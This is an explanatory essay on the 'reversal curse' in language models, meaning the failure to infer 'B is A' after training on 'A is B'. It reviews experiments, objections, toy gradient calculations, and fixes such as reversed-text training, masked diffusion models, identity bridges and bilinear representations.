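A commenter in the same discussion objected to treating the experiment as a test of logic. The commenter accepted that people would reverse both "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" and the sentence about Hawthorne, that they would be right to do so, and that a good enough model should do the same. But the commenter doubted that people do this by matching the sentence to "A is B" and swapping the sides. People probably use much more specific patterns, such as a person's name followed by a creator's title and the thing created. Someone who hears "mighty is the king of the elves" doesn't then answer "Who is the king of the elves?" with "mighty". If people do rely on specific patterns, a model that fails the test may lack detailed knowledge of chancellors and composers rather than basic logic.

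This is a plausible account of people, and it fits the fact that "is" sentences often don't reverse. It is less convincing as an explanation of the models' failure, because the models appear to have the knowledge in question. The same versions of GPT-3 reversed these statements almost perfectly when the statement was in the prompt, so they must have known enough about composers to reverse a sentence about one, whatever patterns they used.

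More recent evidence also counts against missing knowledge as the explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts joined by relations such as "parent of", to separate the effect of the order of the training statements from the effect of whether the model had learned what the inverse relation means. The failures came from the order. When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy on one set of test questions became almost identical.

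The objection still limits what anyone can conclude from the main experiment, because a model that passed the test might have learned something about composers and directors without learning that identity is symmetric.

### Andrew Mayne's challenge

In a blog post, *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, the writer Andrew Mayne questioned the finding itself. According to commenters who discussed the post, Mayne fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise and found that the model could sometimes produce "Tom Cruise" from the description. They thought the important change was training the model on the whole sentence.

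OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users split each example into a prompt and a completion. If the name is in the prompt and the model is trained to predict only the completion, training never makes it more likely to produce the name, so the reverse test, where the model must give the name, would be unfair.

Berglund and colleagues replied that they had trained on both parts, as the paper's appendix states. They also doubted that the new result showed a reversal, because Mayne had used only one name and training might have made "Tom Cruise" more probable whatever the question. Ruling this out would require checking that the name comes up more often after the right description than after an unrelated one.

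"The Reversal Curse" reports a side experiment with Llama-7b that used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only an artificial input placed before the text. After training on thirty versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model gave her name no higher probability after the description of her work than after descriptions of other things.

Commenters also reported that Mayne's method worked for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne. A famous name may be easier to retrieve than an invented one, but with a single name it's hard to tell this apart from a general increase. Mayne's result is therefore weak evidence against the reversal curse. One commenter raised a fair worry about the original experiment, that OpenAI could change how its fine-tuning service works without telling anyone. The Llama results don't depend on that service because the researchers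 trained those models themselves.

### Is it only fine-tuning?

Some commenters thought the experiment showed a weakness of fine-tuning, and that the order of A and B would matter less, or not at all, if the facts were in a strong model's pretraining data.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The name always came first, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date or who had a certain combination of all six attributes. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also seen in training.

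This design removes several doubts about the Hawthorne experiment. The models could learn what a reverse question is and how to answer one from examples about tens of thousands of people. The easiest reverse question gave all six attributes, which almost always matched only one person, and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was still close to zero, even when the researchers wrote five different biographies of each person, mixed the reverse questions in with the biographies from the beginning, or used larger models and up to five million people. By contrast, with varied enough biographies, the models answered more than 96% of forward questions correctly.

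In one version of the data, every sentence began with the full name and the sentences came in random order, so a birth date often came just before the next mention of the name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. Anya Briar Forger spent her early years in Princeton." In the 2023 discussion, one of the researchers behind *The Reversal Curse* had said that a text of this form contains both orders, so the curse would not apply to it. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed on this data too. Presumably the model learns little from the name's second appearance because it can copy the name from the start of the passage without connecting it with the date. Accuracy improved only when some of the facts came before the *first* appearance of the name.

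Ma and colleagues' model scored near zero after training on forward facts alone but reached 50% with a different selection of training data, so Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" is too strong. The experiments are also artificial in their own way, since training only on biographies leaves out the ordinary writing from which a model might learn that people vary their word order. GPT-3's training data included plenty of such writing, so the two sets of experiments partly offset each other's weaknesses.

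The tests with invented people don't measure what a large model learned from ordinary text during pretraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a training passage affects the probability of an output, without retraining the model. When the prompt was "The first President of the United States was" and the output was "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the presidency before the name.

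They then wrote test sentences about things that don't exist. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with "Zorald Pfaff" as its completion. Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong estimated influence, even when reworded. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less, and the estimate stayed the same when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency. The remaining influence seems to have come only from the name appearing, the same effect Berglund and colleagues suspected in Mayne's experiment.

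Translation showed the same asymmetry. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one influential passage of English sentences followed by their translations scored 0.116. It scored 0.030 when the order of the languages was reversed, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

These are estimates of what a small change in training would do to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues warned that their method could miss ways a model might learn to generalize across word orders during a full training run. Allen-Zhu and Li carried out full training runs, and their models didn't learn to generalize this way. Together, the three kinds of evidence make it hard to argue that the asymmetry is only a side effect of fine-tuning.

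### What would test the inference directly?

All this evidence is about whether a model can produce an answer from its weights. To show a failure of inference, a researcher would first need better evidence that the model treats the training sentence as true. The researcher could ask about other consequences of the fact that don't require going from the description to the name, such as whether Hawthorne has ever written music. If the model couldn't answer those questions either, it would have a problem with using the fact at all, and the reverse question would add little information.

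Allen-Zhu and Li ran tests of roughly this kind. They trained models until they could give everyone's birth month correctly, then asked whether a particular person was born in an even-numbered month. The question included the person's name, so no reversal was needed, and the models had been trained on 25,000 similar questions about other people. They still failed unless they wrote down the month first. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in 2023. In one test, it gave celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but when it had to say which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3% of the time. These questions come closer to testing inference than "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" does, and the results suggest that models had trouble drawing even simple conclusions from facts in their weights when no reversal was involved.

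A direct test would also need sentences that should not be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that a test that swaps A and B where the original fact doesn't support the swap may only measure a tendency to reverse too much. A model that reversed every "is" sentence would do very well on the tests with invented composers and directors. One could distinguish it from a model that reasons by training both on "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "Barrington is a member of the Astrobia Film Guild", then checking whether either treats Barrington as the guild's only member.

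The hardest part is distinguishing a failure of inference from a failure of recall. A model that never drew the conclusion and one that can't recall the sentence about Hawthorne will both answer wrongly, and may give the right name the same low probability. Putting the name in the question would help with recall, but then the model would only have to recognize the answer. Putting the whole sentence in the prompt would test whether the model can make the inference at all, but not whether it made it during training. To find that out, researchers have to know what the training step changed in the weights, and why a change that links Hawthorne to the music doesn't change the link from the music to Hawthorne.

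## Why does learning one order leave the other unlearned, and what changes that?

Training an autoregressive model reduces its loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. If the text is "A is B", the loss does not depend on the probability the model would give A after B. We can see how this affects the weights in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

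Suppose a language has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a model predicts each token from the single token before it. The model's only weights are a table of sixteen scores. W[y, x] is the score for y as the next token when x is the current one, and the model converts scores into probabilities with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(W[y, x]) / Σᵥ exp(W[v, x]),

where v runs over all four tokens. If every score starts at zero, each token has a 25% chance of following any other.

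The training text is "A B", so the loss is −log P(B | A). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 1, the changes are

W[B, A]: 1 − P(B | A) = 0.75,

W[y, A]: −P(y | A) = −0.25, for y = A, C or D.

The scores for input B do not appear in the loss, so they stay at zero.

| Next token | Score after A | Probability after A | Score after B | Probability after B |
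|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 17.5% | 0 | 25% |
| B | 0.75 | 47.5% | 0 | 25% |
| C | −0.25 | 17.5% | 0 | 25% |
| D | −0.25 | 17.5% | 0 | 25% |

Repeating the step many times would bring P(B | A) close to 100%, but P(A | B) would still be 25%.

Probability theory connects the two directions if one ignores word order and asks only which items go together, because P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal the probability of A and B together. But *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can get the first product right and the second wrong, because next-token training does nothing to make them agree.

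### What if tokens share weights?

The table exaggerates the separation, because every pair of tokens has a weight of its own. Real models represent each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compute all their scores from embeddings and shared weights. A step on one pair can therefore change the scores of others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied a simple model of this kind, in which the score of y after x is

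s(y | x) = uₓᵀ Θ u_y.

Here uₓ and u_y are the embeddings of x and y, and Θ is a grid of weights that all pairs share. If Θ starts at zero, one step on "A B" changes the reverse score by

Δs(A | B) = (u_A · u_B) × (u_A · u_B − u_A · ū).

The dot stands for the overlap between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical unit vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, and ū is the average of the four embeddings. If A and B have no overlap, the first factor is 0 and the reverse score does not change.

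Suppose A and B overlap by 0.1, while C and D overlap with nothing. The forward score then rises by 0.725, but the reverse score falls by 0.0175 because A was one of the wrong answers in the training step. After B, the scores for C and D fall slightly more, by 0.025, so A now scores 0.0075 higher than they do. After A, B scores 0.975 higher than C and D. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, which would make A's advantage about ten times smaller.

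Zhu and colleagues proved that the separation can last through a whole training run, even when the data contain every pair but one in both orders and so give plenty of evidence that the orders go together. If the training loss falls to some fraction of its starting value, the reverse loss for the remaining pair stays above its own starting value multiplied by that fraction raised to a small power. The power can be arbitrarily close to zero if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With a power of 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed at 91% or more of its own. The result also covers a model that has already learned reversal from earlier pairs and then trains on new ones.

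They obtained a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the neural network behind most language models. Each training text had three tokens: an entity, a symbol for a relation or its inverse, and another entity. When the training data includes a fact in the order being tested, the probability of the right answer approaches 100%. When that order is missing, the probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Berglund and colleagues likewise found that in GPT-3 the right name was no more probable than a random one.

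The proof simplifies a lot, however. In this transformer, the answer depends only on the entity in the prompt, not on the relation symbol, so the model couldn't apply a rule about inverse relations even if one could be learned from the data. An experiment with a 24-layer model partly addresses this limitation. The model was trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one, and after 3,000 passes through the data it did no better than uniform guessing on the missing orders.

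Zhu and colleagues object to fixing the problem with a loss that rewards both orders whenever the text contains one, because training on "John is tall" would then also teach "tall is John". The ambiguity of "is" matters here, since a loss that always rewards the swap cannot distinguish sentences that state an identity from sentences that attribute a property.

### A one-way lookup table

In the online discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper, Nanda described how the asymmetry might arise in a full-sized model that has learned who Tom Cruise's mother is. Early attention would copy information about the previous token to the position of "Cruise", which would then represent "Cruise, preceded by Tom". A unit in a later layer would respond to this combination by making "Mary" the likely next token and passing on the information that "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" should follow.

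A unit that stores the forward fact recognizes "Tom Cruise" through its input weights and produces "Mary" through its output weights. The reverse question needs a different unit, one that recognizes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and produces "Tom". Training on the forward sentence strengthens the first unit but creates no pressure to build the second. Nanda saw no reasonable way for a model to implement the symmetry, and thought language models were working as intended.

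Nanda offered an intuition without measurements, but Ma and colleagues later proved something similar for another one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as every other name of the right type. It may be able to tell that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one. This happens even though Ma and colleagues gave the model a hint by making the embedding of "wife of" the exact opposite of the embedding of "husband of".

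If this account is right, a model should be able to answer reverse questions once its training includes predicting A from B. Several attempts to fix the reversal curse in effect test this prediction.

### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. A sentence that starts with Cruise and ends with Mary Lee Pfeiffer then also appears with Pfeiffer first and Cruise last. The model still predicts from left to right, but it now has to predict the son from the mother.

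In one version, they reversed all the words. In another, they kept names intact, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" did not become "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". They tested both on invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, which always begin with the person's name. For the test, they gave a model all six facts about someone and asked for the name.

| Training text | Full name correct | Last name correct |
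|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Also reversed word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Also reversed with names intact | 99.0% | 0.3% |

This is good evidence for the lookup account. In text reversed word by word, the last name is the first part of the name to appear after the facts, and the model could produce a last name but not a full name. When names were kept intact, the first name came first, and the model could produce a full name but not a last name alone. Even with both kinds of reversed text, the model could not recall a name from a birth date alone, because the name in a reversed biography comes after all six facts and the model had learned to predict it from all of them together.

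The method also worked on invented people like Hawthorne. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on sentences with the name first, adding reversed text with names intact raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0% to 89.7%. Reversing the text in random chunks of up to 25 tokens instead raised it to 99.0%. When the description came first in training and the model had to recall it from the name, keeping names intact raised accuracy to only 6.0%, presumably because it still scrambled the descriptions. Random chunks, which can be long enough to hold a description, raised it to 70.0%.

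The gains were smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. Given the name of a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on partly reversed text named the celebrity within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model with the same amount of ordinary training.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion asked why researchers didn't simply reverse the text. Nanda expected that to work but thought it was "side-stepping the problem", because it is much like adding "B is A" to the data. One of the *Reversal Curse* researchers agreed that it would probably work, but said they had been looking for a model that could infer the reverse without seeing any document in which B came before A. The success of reversed text therefore supports the explanation of the failure but doesn't show that a model can make the inference.

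Training on reversed text can also lead models to make invalid reverse inferences. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains of one-way relations, like "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Carol", which do not imply that Bob likes Alice. When the training text included unmarked passages with the entities reversed, the model made this mistake 44% of the time. Marking the reversed passages eliminated the error.

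### Filling in blanks

Masked training hides some tokens in a text and has the model predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. In the four-token example, "___ B" would give a training step with B as the input and A as the target, so W[A, B] would also rise by 0.75. A masked diffusion model learns this way with anything from none to all of the text hidden, and generates text by starting with blanks and filling them in.

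How much text is hidden during training matters. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of artificial names, each two tokens long. A next-token model answered 100% of forward questions and 0% of backward ones. A model trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden got 21% and 22%. Varying the share raised both scores to 100%. They explain that a small, fixed share may never cover a whole name, so the model would never have to produce the name without seeing part of it.

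Results for larger models are less clear. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4%. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of about LLaDA's size, scored 75.9% and 38.0%. The paper takes this as evidence that LLaDA overcomes the reversal curse. But the gap between LLaDA's two scores is small mostly because it does much worse than the other models on the next line, and it beats Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points on the previous line.

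*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that training a model to fill in blanks also doesn't fully explain why it can answer the reverse question. The blank comes before B in "___ is B" but after B in the reverse question, "B is ___", so a model could in principle learn to fill the first blank and not the second.

The paper attributes this to a stored association that the two cases share. In a one-layer model, B contributes α × Y[A, B] to the score of A, where Y[A, B] is the strength of the association from B to A and α is how much the blank attends to B. Training on "___ is B" raises Y[A, B]. Because Y[A, B] does not depend on position, this can also raise A's score on the reverse question if the blank still attends to B from the other side.

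To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on strings in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. When the order was reversed, masked models recovered the lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on string length, while autoregressive models scored 0%. Reverse accuracy also depended on how the model encoded position. With ten-token strings, it was 11.5% for a method that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% for the method most language models use, and 99.8% for one that only adjusts attention according to distance.

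These strings contained no relation words, so the experiment shows transfer between positions but doesn't show that models understand "parent of" and "child of" as inverses. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain how models learn which relations are inverses, or when sharing associations would make models reverse too much.

### One fact or two entries?

Masked training might lead a model to store a fact once, in a form it can use in either direction, or to store it separately for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to find out which. Their training data stated many facts in both orders, so that models could learn that the relations were reversible, but stated the test facts only in the forward order.

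They trained one group of models to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. They also adapted the method to autoregressive models by showing the model a sentence with blanks and having it predict the complete sentence. Models given ordinary next-token training scored near zero. The table shows the share of reverse questions that the other models answered correctly, and the result when the source was never hidden. The source is the item that comes first in the forward sentence and answers the reverse question.

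| Data | Two-sided model with blanks | Autoregressive model with blanks | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The differences between the two middle columns may not be due to the training method, because the researchers used different pretrained models for the last two datasets. The zeros are more informative because they show that models that never had to predict the source couldn't produce it, even though they had read it many times alongside the target.

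In the experiments with artificial symbols, the researchers varied which parts of a sentence they hid. Hiding the source was enough for the autoregressive model to have some success, but the two-sided model did reliably well only when they hid both the source and the target.

Another test shows that the underlying problem is what the model has been trained to predict, rather than order itself. The researchers trained a bidirectional model on "A > B", where ">" stands for a relation, and hid every part except B at some point during training. The model then scored 0% when asked to complete the forward question "A > ___". B had been visible in every training example, but the model had only used it to predict the other parts. Order matters in ordinary next-token training because the model always uses earlier text to predict later text.

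The successful models had learned more than that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they could use "glon" to recall "femp" in a correctly reversed sentence. But they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which would have been false.

To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal activity just before the model answered a forward question with activity just before it answered the matching reverse question. The two were far apart, with no sign of a shared representation. They then looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, like the step from "king" to "queen" that sometimes also leads from "man" to "woman". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two other facts. It could not tell reversals from steps to unrelated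 facts in the autoregressive model, and in the two-sided model it mainly confused them with steps to other facts about the same source.

They concluded that the models store the two directions as separate entries. They cautioned that the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated but still systematic mapping between a fact and its reverse could exist.

Another reason for caution is that the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activity just before answering could look very different even if both answers came from one fact stored elsewhere in the network.

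Experiments that edit facts avoid this difficulty, since changing a fact shared by both directions should change the answers in both. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, report that editing methods designed for autoregressive models don't change the answers to reverse questions when applied to diffusion models. They traced this to the first attention layer, which mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever name is visible. The next few layers use this mixture as the key to look up the fact, so forward and reverse questions use different keys.

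Guo and colleagues then built an editor that writes an entry for each direction. Reverse accuracy on a set of edited facts rose from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% for another diffusion model, Dream. This result supports separate entries more strongly than the comparison of internal activity does, although it comes from different models.

### Reversal without reversed examples

Ma and colleagues' 50% score, mentioned earlier, came from an autoregressive model trained without reversed facts. They added statements to the training data that are true of anyone, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", and called these an identity bridge.

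A two-by-two table illustrates why this can work. Suppose its columns are the inputs Alice and Bob, and its rows are the outputs Alice and Bob. The forward fact requires a high score, say 1, for Bob given Alice. The identity statements require a 1 for Alice given Alice and for Bob given Bob. Training doesn't directly determine the fourth cell, Alice given Bob.

In the model that Ma and colleagues analyzed, gradient descent favors tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when a table repeats the same pattern. If the fourth cell is 0, the norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, every row is the same and the norm is 2. Training therefore sets the fourth cell to 1, which is the reverse association. The word "wife" in the question then favors Alice over Bob. Without the identity statements, only one cell has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when the others are 0.

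This needed some adjustment to work in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, and the model often answered "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". Adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each forward fact, worked. This sentence adds no new information, but it makes Alice the correct prediction after "the wife of", which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the source has to be a target. The model still had to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob, because no training example gave Bob as the clue and Alice as the answer.

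Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* offers a possible reason. When its researchers gave every person and relation a single embedding instead of a multi-token name, standard transformers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one order. Their mean reciprocal ranks were between 0.81 and 0.98. (The score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) When the researchers gave each person a two-token name, accuracy was 0%.

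They think the failure occurs because the model does not bind together its different representations of the same person. It forms one in its lower layers when it reads a name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name. Nanda described the same asymmetry between inputs and outputs, but they treat it as a defect that a better design could correct.

They also identify a problem with similar names. Let a and b be the model's representations of two people, α and β the patterns of activity that produce them, g_a and g_b the loss gradients for a and b, and η the step size. One training step then changes a by

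Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α · β) g_b.

The first term is the change that a needs. The second comes from the other person and grows with the overlap between α and β. So some overlap between Hawthorne and his music would help with reversal, but overlap between Hawthorne and someone called Hawthorn would hinder it.

To deal with the binding problem, the researchers used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model predicts the representation it would form if it read a name, rather than the name's tokens, so a person has the same representation as a clue and as an answer. This produced substantial reversal, but performance could drop to near zero in deeper models when twenty people shared each first or last name. Adding memory layers that keep different names apart restored much of the lost performance, but these layers didn't help without the JEPA design.

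The researchers acknowledge that they had to help the model by specifying where in the text each person's representation would be. The memory layers also assume that every name belongs to a different person or thing, which would cause problems with synonyms. Their result seems to conflict with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose 24-layer model could not reverse facts even with one-token names. One likely reason is the amount of data, since Zhu and colleagues' model had 140 two-way pairs to learn from, while the binding experiments used at least 2,500 entities and trained for three million steps.

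*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the view that each direction always needs its own training. The researchers trained autoregressive models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement of who someone's father or mother was, though the models could work this out from statements about sons, daughters, husbands and wives.

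The outcome depended on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step and so discourages complicated solutions. Every model failed when weight decay was low. With more weight decay, some models answered nearly all the missing questions, while others with the same settings and a different random start still failed. Ma and colleagues also saw an effect: as they increased weight decay, accuracy rose from 12% to 55% and then fell.

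Kim and colleagues found that, inside a successful model, a relation behaved like a matrix M linking the representations of two people, as in the formula sᵀMo, where s represents the first person and o the second. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives the inverse relation, so the matrix for "husband" then works for "wife". Nanda could not see a way to implement this symmetry, and this is one. When the researchers edited a fact in such a model, its reverse changed too, but in models without this structure it did not.

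The family structure made the task easier than recalling Hawthorne from his music. Relatives shared a surname, so a model could narrow the answer to about three people without knowing any reverse facts, and there were only eight relations to learn. But guessing among three people gives about 33% accuracy, far below the successful models' scores of over 98%. Zhu and colleagues' first proof doesn't cover these models because it assumed fixed, random embeddings. A model that learns its embeddings can arrange them so that one set of weights works in both directions.

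### Is a second entry an inference?

Coda-Forno and colleagues see separate entries as a sign that masked training has not produced the generalization expected of a unified concept. But in an appendix they allow that the two-sided model's behavior may count as generalization, and they call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate".

Whether a model inferred "B is A" depends on how it acquired that fact, not on how it stores it. A librarian with a list of composers and their works could use it to make a second list arranged by work, while a librarian at another branch could be given both lists. Both would end up with two lists, but only the first librarian would have derived one from the other.

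By this standard, models trained on reversed text have not inferred the reverse fact, because the text contained it. Masked models are an intermediate case. Training on "___ > B" directly teaches them to predict A from B, but they must still infer that a question using the inverse relation has the same answer. They learn this from other facts and apply it to new ones.

The models trained on identity bridges and invented families more plausibly inferred their answers. Neither was trained on an example that went from the relevant clue to the answer, and both combined a fact learned in one direction with regularities in the rest of the data. Left-to-right prediction therefore makes the reversal curse likely but not inevitable. Nanda's explanation seems right for a model that learns an isolated fact about Hawthorne, but too pessimistic about what autoregressive models can learn when the data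 and training settings favor a shared structure.

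## Should a good learner have picked up the reverse anyway?

Next-token training on "A is B" doesn't directly teach a model "B is A". But models often learn more than any single training sentence teaches, because they pick up regularities across many texts. Berglund and colleagues thought that one of these regularities was that people tend to state facts in both orders, and that a good learner would have used it.

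### The argument from how people write

They called this meta-learning, or learning how to learn. After reading that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, a learner that had picked up this habit would also give her name a higher probability after "The first woman to travel to space was".

A footnote in *The Reversal Curse* states the regularity formally. Suppose that n is a name and d a description, and that "n is d" occurs in the training distribution D. Let n′ and d′ be a name and a description that also occur in D, but paired at random. The claim is that

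P_D("d is n") > P_D("d′ is n′").

If people write that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, they are more likely to write "The first woman in space was Tereshkova" than a random combination such as "The ninth Chancellor of Germany was Tereshkova".

The reverse is almost certainly more likely to appear than a random combination, since random combinations are nearly always false and people seldom write them. But this claim is weak because it doesn't specify how much more likely the reverse is. The paper supports it with an example rather than a count. The 2023 introduction said the reverse "is more likely to appear", which became "intuitively more likely" in the later version.

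It's less clear that this regularity justifies criticizing the models. Berglund and colleagues note that both orders often appear in the same document. An article might say that Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model can predict the name there by copying it from the previous sentence, so storing the reverse in its weights wouldn't improve the prediction. Training rewards storing the reverse only when the second order appears in a separate document, where there is nothing to copy from. That must happen often for famous people, but it's unclear how often it happens for anyone else.

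Berglund and colleagues also separate what a good learner would do from what training does. They write that it "would make rational sense" for an update on "A is B" to add information about A to the model's representation of B. But they call the update myopic, because it doesn't account for having to predict A from B later. They add that this doesn't rule out meta-learning, since earlier training could have shaped the network so that one update stores a fact in both directions. The models Kim and colleagues trained on invented families seem to have learned something like this.

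### How far does caution go?

A learner that knows "is" has several meanings might hesitate to reverse a sentence. A worked example shows how much this uncertainty should lower the probability the learner gives to the correct name.

Suppose a learner has read "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and now has to complete "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is". It has 1,000 candidate names, and it thinks there is only a 20% chance that this "is" reverses. If it does, the answer is Hawthorne. If it doesn't, the learner has no idea and gives each name a chance of 1 in 1,000. Writing r for the chance that the sentence reverses,

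P(Hawthorne) = r + (1 − r) × 1/1,000.

With r = 0.2, this comes to 20.08%. Every other name gets 0.08%.

| Chance that "is" reverses | Hawthorne | Each other name | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.08% | 0.08% | 251 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |

Hawthorne is no more likely than the other names only if the learner is certain that the sentence does not reverse. The experiments found no advantage for the correct name. They could have missed a doubling, as in the third row, but most of the runs would have detected a fivefold advantage. With 1,000 candidates, a learner would show that advantage if it gave reversal a chance of only 0.4%. A learner that put the chance lower would hold a strong, mistaken belief that "is the composer of" does not reverse, so caution would not explain its failure.

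The example also favors the learner by assuming that a sentence that can't be reversed gives no information about who wrote the music, even though a co-composer's name would be a correct answer.

### Is a missing sentence evidence?

The absence of "B is A" is itself evidence, as the commenter pointed out. The 20% example leaves this evidence out, so it makes the commenter's case look weaker than it is. Another commenter argued more forcefully that if 20,000 people said "A is B" and nobody ever said "B is A", a listener would suspect that people probably weren't supposed to admit that B is A. A model that imitates people might then refuse to say it.

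The absence of the reverse order can be very informative. Suppose writers put the description first three times in ten, each choosing independently. The chance that thirty sentences would all put the name first is 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. A learner that has seen thirty such sentences about Hawthorne should conclude that, for whatever reason, people don't write about his music in the other order.

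But that conclusion is about how often a text begins with "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", and the test prompt already supplies those words. The learner only has to predict the name that comes next, and it has never seen the title with any name except Hawthorne's. Even if the opening is unexpected, a good learner should still expect Hawthorne's name to follow.

The suggestion that people avoid saying "B is A" is different, because it would make the right name less likely. But it doesn't fit the data in the main experiment, where half of the documents used that order, with the description first. Also, if the models had learned to avoid the right name, its probability should have fallen clearly below that of the other names, and it didn't.

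A learner that never saw the reversed sentence in training can reasonably treat it as unlikely to appear, but should still be able to complete it when given the beginning.

### Is the ideal worth meeting?

The commenter who suggested that one-way lookup might be a feature also raised a more general objection, which would apply even if a perfect learner would have given the right name. The commenter argued that critics who measure an approximate system against an ideal should show that falling short causes harm in practice. If it doesn't, the finding may discredit the ideal instead. The commenter quoted Wittgenstein, who said that finding a contradiction in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic containing one could be very useful.

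A model gains little from learning to reverse facts. If people ask a reversed question even occasionally, it will appear in the training text and the model can memorize the answer. If nobody asks it, the model loses nothing by getting it wrong. Learning to reverse facts would also require the network to build two-way links and learn which relations allow them.

Later work gives some support to the argument that storing the reverse of each fact takes too much capacity. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models that do reverse facts seem to store each direction as a separate entry, which would use up capacity. But the argument also assumes that this is why models don't learn the reverse, as the commenter admitted. The simpler explanation is that ordinary training never pushes a model to form the second entry, in which case the missing entry isn't evidence that storing it would take too much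 capacity.

The commenter considered, as a possible way out of the dilemma, that reversed questions might each be rare but together common enough to limit how good a model can become. The commenter doubted this and predicted that a fix would bring no large gains on benchmarks that don't deliberately reverse questions, except possibly on trivia quizzes.

The commenter found it more plausible that the flaw had not mattered yet because models still had so much to learn about ordinary questions, but would slow their progress once they had mastered those. The commenter still thought a large effect unlikely, because people had spent six years wrongly predicting that language models were about to stop improving. Pretraining models of different sizes on reversed text would test the idea.

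Golovneva and colleagues later found a gain in the forward direction too. On the questions about celebrities and their parents, models trained on both normal and reversed text were better at naming the parent than models trained only on the normal text. The commenter called the general improvement the researchers reported "mildly surprising". But the gain is weak evidence that reversal itself matters, because naming the parent requires no reversal and some of the gain may come from training on the same material a second time.

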